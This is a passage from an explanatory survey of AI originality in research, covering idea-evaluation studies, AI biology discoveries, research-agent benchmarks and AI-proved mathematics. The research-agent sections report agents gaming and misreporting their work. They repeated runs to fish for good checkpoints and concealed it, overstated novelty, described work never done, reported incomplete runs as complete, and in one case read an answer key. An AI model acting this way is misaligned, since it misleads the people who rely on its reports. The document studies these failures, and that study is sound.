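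The evidence that the model's ideas ended up worse is less clear. Each project had four or five reviews, and if every review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on all these measures except novelty. But people who read about the same failed experiment will tend to mark it down together, so it is safer to count each idea once, and then none of the final differences is significant. With only 43 ideas of widely varying quality, a gap of half a point could be luck.

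The larger fall in the scores of the model's ideas is statistically significant even when each idea counts once. On effectiveness, they fell 1.83 points further than the human ideas. The test can detect this because it compares each idea's score before and after someone carries it out, so differences in quality between ideas cancel out. For example, if two ideas score 8 and 4 on paper, then 6 and 2 once carried out, their final scores are far apart, which makes the group's average uncertain, but both fell by 2.

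Careless work does not seem to explain the fall either. The people who carried out model ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers also found the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the method would work. One thought Conceptual Pivot Prompting, a model's idea for reducing social bias, would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful". The finished project scored 4.0 overall.

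Nearly all the reviewers considered the results once they were available. One pointed out that another of the model's ideas, Empathetic Cascading Networks, did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also raised problems that they had almost entirely overlooked when reading the written proposals. For example, some projects compared their method only with the simplest alternatives, and some methods needed so much computing that few people would adopt them.

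The model was also worse at judging what was practical. Six of its 24 ideas called for people to rate a model's output, and the researchers carrying them out all switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. For one of the six, the first reviewers had been excited by a plan to work with native speakers of different languages, and a later reviewer complained that an LLM judge was a poor substitute. However, when Si and colleagues left these six out, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

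Stricter reviewing can't be the whole explanation, because the human ideas went through the same reviews. Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that people who run experiments have learned which kinds of method tend to disappoint, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a promising proposal without that experience.

Individual ideas' scores on paper were also mostly only weakly related to their scores after execution. Among the model's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Training a model on experts' first impressions might therefore reward it for sounding exciting.

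Some of the model's ideas scored well. Among eight finished projects selected at random, the one with the highest overall score, 5.3, was based on a person's idea, but the next three were based on the model's.

All these ideas were about prompting, where experiments are cheap and a researcher can finish one in weeks. The results may differ for research that needs new data or costly training. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the models of 2026, so it is not known whether these models' ideas lose as much when people carry them out.

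### Ideas that change along the way

The rule against changing the method made the comparison fair, but researchers usually do change their methods as they work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with. They traced eight projects to see what changed and why. In one, a team wanted to use only a few hundred examples to train a program to describe tables in sentences. The first experiments suggested that copying facts from a table was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing good sentences was not. The team therefore kept the part that copied facts and replaced the rest with a language model that had already learned to write.

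Nobody had that result when the team proposed its first idea. Si and colleagues held the method fixed, so they measured how good an idea was as first written, not how good it might have become if a researcher had developed it. A weak first idea from a person or a model can still lead to a good one.

An idea's text doesn't show whether it has survived a test, either. Li and Chen took 26 ideas that their authors had carried out and paired each with a rewritten version that nobody had tried. A judge that saw only the texts rated the untested version higher in ten pairs, and giving it access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may really be better, but no one can tell without running the experiments.

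### Two systems for proposing treatments and mechanisms

In biology, a laboratory experiment can support a hypothesis regardless of how reviewers would have rated it. Two systems from 2025 became well-known examples. The first, Google's AI co-scientist, ran on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist describes a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks the hypotheses.

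Google's team asked the system which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose a few for testing. Several, but not all, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Earlier evidence already supported some of these, so their success is better evidence of the system's ability to pick from the literature than of its originality. Its suggestions for treating liver scarring also had an effect on liver tissue grown in the laboratory, but an outside researcher told *New Scientist* that all the drugs were already known to act against scarring.

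The best-known result from Google's co-scientist concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had found through experiments how one family of mobile DNA spread to many different species of bacteria, but they had not published the answer. The DNA builds its own protein shell and attaches it to tails taken from different phages, which lets it enter different species. They gave the co-scientist the question and some background, and two days later it returned a list of hypotheses with this explanation at the top. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

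The hypothesis was correct and nobody had published it, but much of the material was already in print. A 2023 paper by the same team had reported that the DNA takes tails from phages, and the system had that paper. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, but in separate pieces. The result resembles Swanson's proposal about fish oil, except that the Imperial team knew there was a puzzle worth solving and gave the system a clear statement of it.

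The second system, Robin, came from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. People gave it a disease to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It suggested drugs and a way to test them. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round of experiments.

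In the first round, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the cells' ability to clear waste. Robin then suggested ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japanese doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. It worked even better. FutureHouse reported that nobody had proposed ripasudil for macular degeneration. Other researchers had already linked ROCK to the disease, so the new idea was to treat it with this particular drug. The experiments used cells in a dish, so they could not show that ripasudil would help patients.

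### An enzyme system and a dispute over who found it first

The most recent of these cases began as a search for something unusual, with no particular hypothesis to test. Anthropic's announcement *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes a pattern in phage DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

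People chose to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that biologists already knew the genes for these enzymes in bacteria often sit beside a partner gene and stretches of DNA that produce other RNAs. The team gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins.

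The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. One agent was examining the DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. Before it reported the find, it worked out how many repeats there were and checked both known systems and published papers for anything similar.

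The system has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The repeats therefore seem to be in use. But as Constantin reports, the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on them. In a version of the announcement updated in late October, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

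In Peirce's terms, Claude found a surprising fact, and nobody has yet confirmed an explanation for it. Noticing such a fact can matter a great deal. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, for example, as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. The co-scientist, by contrast, proposed an explanation that experiments supported.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had already identified the system's enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to notice the array and the partner protein, but Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told CNN that his group's unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). The Copenhagen team had been studying the enzymes for four years, according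 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

Mestre had also used Claude while finishing his doctorate, and kept drafts and analyses of these systems on a private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to *The New York Times*, Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

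If Anthropic is right about that, Claude may have found the pattern independently. In Boden's terms, the finding could then be P-creative but not H-creative, because the Copenhagen group found it first. Outsiders can't settle this yet because Mestre has not published the work they would need to compare with the announcement.

When a model's output matches unpublished work, the match can be evidence of originality or a reason to doubt it, depending on what the model could have seen. The co-scientist's match counted in its favour because the Imperial team had kept the answer from the system. The Copenhagen match is harder to interpret because the drafts had passed through Claude.

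Outside scientists also disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts". He noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, because they had started with a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data. Both could be right, since experts had chosen a family of enzymes in which a discovery was plausible, but nobody told the agent to look for repeats.

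### Successes without the failures

These cases show that a model can sometimes propose or notice something that holds up in the laboratory, but not how often. Suppose only 2% of a system's hypotheses are right. If its developers test 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A paper about that one success could be completely accurate and still lead readers to greatly overestimate the system.

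Ideas and results can be selected when the system ranks its own ideas, when experts choose which ones to test, and when developers decide which results to announce. The first of these stages is visible for the enzyme system, which produced 19 reports from thousands of candidate families. To estimate how reliable Claude's choices were, a reader would also need to know how many of the 19 described something both real and new, and how many other searches the company had tried. Si and colleagues make a similar point about earlier projects, which had tested too few of their models' ideas to support statistical conclusions.

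Expert selection is fine if the aim is to find a treatment. A biologist with good judgment and a model that produces many ideas may make a productive team. But it is a mistake to credit the model alone with the team's success rate.

Some announcements do report the failures. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14, but that only 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked, depending on the set-up. The success rate for targets is higher because a target counts as a success if any design binds to it. With ten independent designs and a 22% chance for each, at least one would work about 92% of the time. The designs did better than the 10% to 15% that the company gives as typical of such projects, although other projects may have had easier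 or harder targets. The task was narrower than forming a hypothesis, since people had already decided what the protein should do.

Human scientists publish selectively too, so it would be unfair to compare all of a model's failures with people's published successes. Si and colleagues avoided this by choosing ideas at random and including every finished project. A laboratory version would draw proposals at random from a model and from biologists, hide their sources from the people running the experiments, and publish every result. It would be expensive, partly because many experiments would probably find nothing.

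## How research agents fare on open questions

The scientists who tested the co-scientist's and Robin's proposals did the laboratory work themselves and could drop a bad idea along the way. A research agent is a language model that plans, runs code or experiments and writes up results over many steps, so it can take a project from question to finished paper on its own. Suppose the city council asked one why takings fell on Mill Street. The agent could fail in imagination, by never thinking of the parking; in judgement, by dropping that idea after looking at two weeks of receipts; or in honest reporting, by claiming to have compared ten streets when it had compared two.

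Research agents do best when they can use a score to tell whether they are succeeding. An open question has no such score, so the agent has to decide what would count as an answer. On tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models succeed about half the time on work that takes a skilled person 27 hours. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that Google's research agent of that name tried to beat the best published results on 107 problems, most of them in AI, and succeeded on 86. They also reran its code to confirm the results and found that none of the 1,814 references in its papers were invented.

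### Questions that the graders had already answered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two papers that were finished but not yet published. They gave each question to an agent, then asked the original papers' authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

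One question was how a chatbot's personality is structured and how well developers can control it. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments.

| Mark | Paper on chatbot personalities | Paper on changes in data |
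|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall marks are clear rejections, but originality was not the main problem. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents rejected them after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They had tried their most ambitious ideas first, so giving up early left them with the weaker ones. The agent studying personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

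David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded that paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later found, along with minor ones. One reviewer, another copy of the agent's own model, did not accept any draft in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same weak research design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

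Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped their more impressive claims when the results didn't support them. The agents also handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. So these two projects failed mainly because of the agents' poor judgement.

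Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A different set-up might also have helped, though nearly all the same problems appeared when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. They have not yet reported results for newer models.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested invention more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way of post-training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

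Epoch compared the two models' methods with one from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In subjects such as programming, a model in training often learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers' method also uses written feedback, such as an error message, that explains why an attempt failed.

Epoch measured each agent's gain over an existing method as a share of the human method's gain. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and the human one scored 60, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15%. Sol's share was 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's share was 2%, according to Epoch's full report (Owen, 2026).

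Agents with access to the human method still fell short of the published result. Fable 5 did so when the researchers gave it the paper, as did two newer models that had probably encountered the method in training. Of those two, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Some of the original shortfall, which looks like a failure of imagination, may therefore have come from carrying out ideas badly, but the test can't show how much.

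Unlike the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, Sol and Fable 5 also misled their readers. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. If the scores of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own repeats at all.

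Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were. Astra's write-up did not mention the human method Astra had partly copied. A reader relying on the write-up alone could easily credit the agent with someone else's idea. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how deliberate the misleading reports were.

ScientistTwo's results seem to conflict with Epoch's because the two measure different things. Nam and colleagues count any improvement on a published result as a success. Epoch's agents had to match the gain from a particular human invention, so they could beat the existing method and still fall far short. Epoch has reported on only one invention so far, and another might have been easier to match.

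### Fifteen directions chosen by scientists

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former researchers at American national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One was to find how much noise in a quantum computer a certain calculation can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents attempted all 15. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

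The scientists also set the conditions for success, which the agents could read in advance. The three checks covered whether the paper truthfully described the work (integrity), whether all the required files were there (completeness), and whether the paper met the scientist's standard for a successful study. A submission had to satisfy every item in a check to pass it.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity items satisfied | Other items satisfied | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's standard, out of 15 |
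|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 54–65% | 44–53% | 0 each |

None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only one submission, a paper by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it did not meet the scientist's standard.

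Requiring every item to pass is very strict. An agent with a 98% chance of satisfying each of 50 independent items would satisfy all 50 only 36% of the time. Some papers came close, as the last column of the table shows, so the total of zero makes the strongest agents look worse than they were.

Because scientists supplied the directions, the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can do work that stands up to scrutiny, and is a weaker test of whether it can have an original idea. The agents still had to choose their methods, and for about half of the directions they had to work out which experiment would answer the question. More submissions broke requirements about method (120) than about originality or the use of earlier literature (63).

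Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. For example, Fable 5 planned experiments at two settings but left four of the experiments at one setting off its schedule. It then checked its progress against that schedule and reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote this up as a limitation or carried on with a poorer solution instead of continuing to try.

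### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

The integrity failures were often serious. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 described work the agent had never done. Lee and colleagues call the submissions that failed this check "not honest". That is a fair description of the papers, but it could suggest that the agents usually made up their results.

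*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might report the accuracy of one version of a program as if it belonged to another. Lee and colleagues likewise found only two submissions in which the agent had typed a result into the code and presented it as computed.

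A misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one. Searching the files for the reported value would miss between 87% and 95% of misplaced numbers, so someone has to check which experiment produced each one. Another problem is that 68 papers claimed work nobody had done.

The figure of 114 failures depends partly on the judge. GPT-6 Astra marked every submission, including its own, which came top. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model mark 30 of the submissions again, and it passed twice as many as Astra had. But it ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so Astra probably didn't come top just because it favoured its own papers.

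### A community of 936 agents

The largest study of research agents so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. People provided the equipment, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of the experiments were on small language models.

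Two Gemini models then rated agent studies against 202 comparable human preprints from the same months, without seeing the authors' names.

| Quality, on a 10-point scale | Agents' score compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Claims no stronger than the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of the experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

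The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so the overall advantage does not show that agents in general are more rigorous than people.

The ratings are also doubtful. The Gemini models received only the text of each paper. In a separate test, all 21 versions of a text-only judge failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that automated judges favoured a model's research questions where experts preferred the human ones. If the Gemini models have the same bias, the true gap in novelty is larger than 0.39 points.

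The score for careful claims is particularly hard to accept, since a journal that the agents founded and ran flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none, which is much the same mistake Nguyen had criticised. A study of three streets, for example, might find no significant fall in takings because three streets are too few to detect one. The score may reflect even more overclaiming in human preprints, or raters may have rewarded cautious wording they could not check.

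The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 studies by agents with 166 papers by humans that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| What the study did | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
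| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies identified a problem in a test the agents had built themselves, but didn't offer a solution. The gap is much wider than in the Gemini ratings, partly because conferences choose papers for their new contributions, while nobody selected the agents' studies this way. The 90% figure therefore overstates how often an ordinary human project produces something new. A fairer comparison would include the human papers that the conferences rejected. Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

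Agents caught faults better when they ran code than when they only read a paper. Reviewers at the agents' journal that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The journal's editor, itself an agent, read the programs behind three submissions and found that one of them looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

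### Agents that choose their own question

People set the topic or the question in all these studies, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports the results of leaving the question to the agent. The agent, which runs on GPT-6.1 Sol, first lists recent technologies and looks for problems outside computing that they might help solve. It writes at least twelve candidate questions and revises or discards any that fail certain checks, for example because the answer simply follows from the definitions. GPT-6 Astra criticises the best five. The agent then chooses one, carries out the study and writes the paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the analysis and reviews the draft.

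The agent considered 77 questions across five runs and finished a paper in every run without research advice from a person. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is usually lower than that of the main conference. No human experts graded them, so the results show that an agent can choose a question and complete a study of it, but not that its questions were good.

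Fujimura's 13 earlier development runs show more about where the questions came from. In one run, the instructions set the field as computer science, and 7 of the 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage and similar problems, which resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the agent's own work. Seven questions from the previous run, which had used nearly the same instructions, matched questions in this one, although neither run had access to the other.

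Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting social problems that the agent could study with public data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates were about society, and the agent chose to study how authorities monitor drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that one sentence from a person can largely determine the subjects an agent seems to come up with on its own.

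Some agents have had similar freedom in other fields. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that worked within limits people had set, choosing a question about calibrating equipment in a physics laboratory and assessing the resulting experiment. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents only a short description of a topic or field and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

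Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that agents can already do much of the routine work of theoretical research, at least in the areas they tried. But the agents produced results faster than the two researchers could review them, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. Until someone does that review, nobody knows how much of the output is both correct and new. Software can check the formal proofs, but people still have to decide whether the theorems are interesting.

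## What proofs of open problems show about originality

Most tests of a model's originality depend on somebody's opinion, but in mathematics a computer can check a proof step by step. If a model's proof passes this check and nobody had proved the theorem before, the argument is correct however it reads, and at least the result is new.

The usual tool for checking proofs by computer is Lean, a program in which people or models write a statement and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

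Someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the paper's claim. Torres describes a paper from November 2026 in which OpenAI determines how fast the work of multiplying two square matrices must grow with their size. The paper's theorem includes methods that use division, but the Lean version covers only methods that don't.

### A year of solved problems

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

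On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

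The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was proved in November. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal 0) determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that it is never above 7/8. That limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly √x. For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

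Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had found it with the company's Claude models. The proof also covers a family of related functions. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Alpöge set the direction by combining two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and he credits Claude with much of what followed. In *No. 035*, Torres (2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without an expert guiding it.

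*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares this wave with earlier progress by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

### A new code in the Unique Games proof

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles such as painting each town on a map in one of k colours when every road has a rule. Once you choose a colour for the town at one end of a road, the rule allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because you can try each colour for one town and follow the roads from there.

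The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. It is about puzzles where no colouring obeys every rule. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a huge collection of problems that researchers believe have none.

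This difficulty carries over to many practical problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area usually encode each town's colour as a long table of 0s and 1s, then test the table by reading only a few entries. The best-known encoding, the long code, has an entry for every possible set of colours, and the entry is 1 if the set includes the town's colour. With three colours there are eight sets. A red town gets a 1 for red alone, red and green, red and blue, and all three together, and a 0 for the other four. With 30 colours the table has more than a billion entries. Another encoding, the short code, keeps only some of these entries.

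A noise test checks whether a table encodes a colour. It picks a set at random, switches each colour in or out of the set with a small probability, such as 1%, and compares the table's entries for the old and new sets. If the table encodes red, the entries differ only when red has switched, so they agree 99% of the time. A table that records whether each set contains more than half of the colours doesn't encode any single colour, and when there are many colours its entries agree only about 94% of the time.

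Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Her messages appear in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post by her husband (Aaronson, 2026). The proof uses this code rather than the long code or the short code. The code is recursive, meaning that its larger versions are built from smaller ones.

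Human researchers had already made progress on the problem. Khot's *2 to 2 Exposition* explains that an earlier proof of a related conjecture established this one "half-way", in a technical sense. When rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). The problem was therefore within human reach, but the model's method surprised an expert who knew the existing codes well.

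Moshkovitz gave her first impressions on the night of the release, and found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI model. The Lean formalisation settles whether the proof is correct, but her judgement that the code is new could still change if someone finds a closely similar one in another field.

### Whether models only search or recombine

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems in djbinder's count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's release. This is some evidence against the possible objection that a model finds proofs by trying possibilities until one works. If it did, one would expect it to do best at counterexamples, since a single exception is enough to disprove a general claim.

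These shares are only indirect evidence about originality, because a counterexample can take as much imagination as a general proof. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, for example, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

Another sceptical view is that models only recombine what people have already written. That describes several of the results fairly well.

| Result | What it drew on | What seems new |
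|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Ideas from a distant branch of mathematics | Using them on this problem |
| Zeta zeros never above 7/8 | Two existing methods of comparison | A way to make the methods compatible |
| Two geometry problems in OpenAI's list | A technique of the mathematician Roman Sauer | Using it on two very different problems |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | Two other results from the same release | A route around a step that had defeated earlier attempts |
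| Unique Games Conjecture | Decades of work on codes and noise tests | The code itself |

The result on zeta zeros shows that a theorem can be more surprising than the method used to prove it. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined anyone could prove so strong a partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

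Sauer's technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that he was "stunned" to find it in two of the model's solutions, which he calls deeply creative. He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. If that is right, recombining known techniques doesn't distinguish a model from most mathematicians. In Boden's terms, much of this work is combining or exploring.

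The proof about fractions shows a little more originality. In 1970, mathematicians proved that no single procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a whole-number solution. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need that definition. Dropping the assumption that a proof must use one is closer to what Kekulé did with benzene than joining two familiar methods is, though it changes the strategy of the proof and not the rules of mathematics.

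### Structures that a model could not build

In August 2026, the benchmark in *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) gave a much less favourable result. Its problems were meant to be ones that a model could not solve from memory or by a routine search. Each problem concerns an operation, ◇, that combines any two elements of a set to give an element of that set, and a law the operation must obey. For example, the law x ◇ y = y ◇ x means that the order of the elements makes no difference.

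A set with only one element obeys every law trivially. The model has to decide whether any larger set can obey a given law, and prove its answer. If the set could be finite, a computer could find it by trying bigger and bigger sets. The researchers therefore use only laws that no finite set of two or more elements can obey. That leaves two possibilities, which require different kinds of answer:

- **Proof side.** The law forces all elements to be equal. The model must derive x = y.
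- **Construction side.** An infinite set obeys the law. The model must invent one and show that it works.

To rule out finite sets, the researchers use a property that infinite sets lack. On a finite set, an operation that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element. This fails for the whole numbers starting from 0, where adding 1 never sends two numbers to the same place but never reaches 0. For each law, a program proves that some part of the law never sends two elements to the same place, and that if this part also reached every element, all the elements would be equal.

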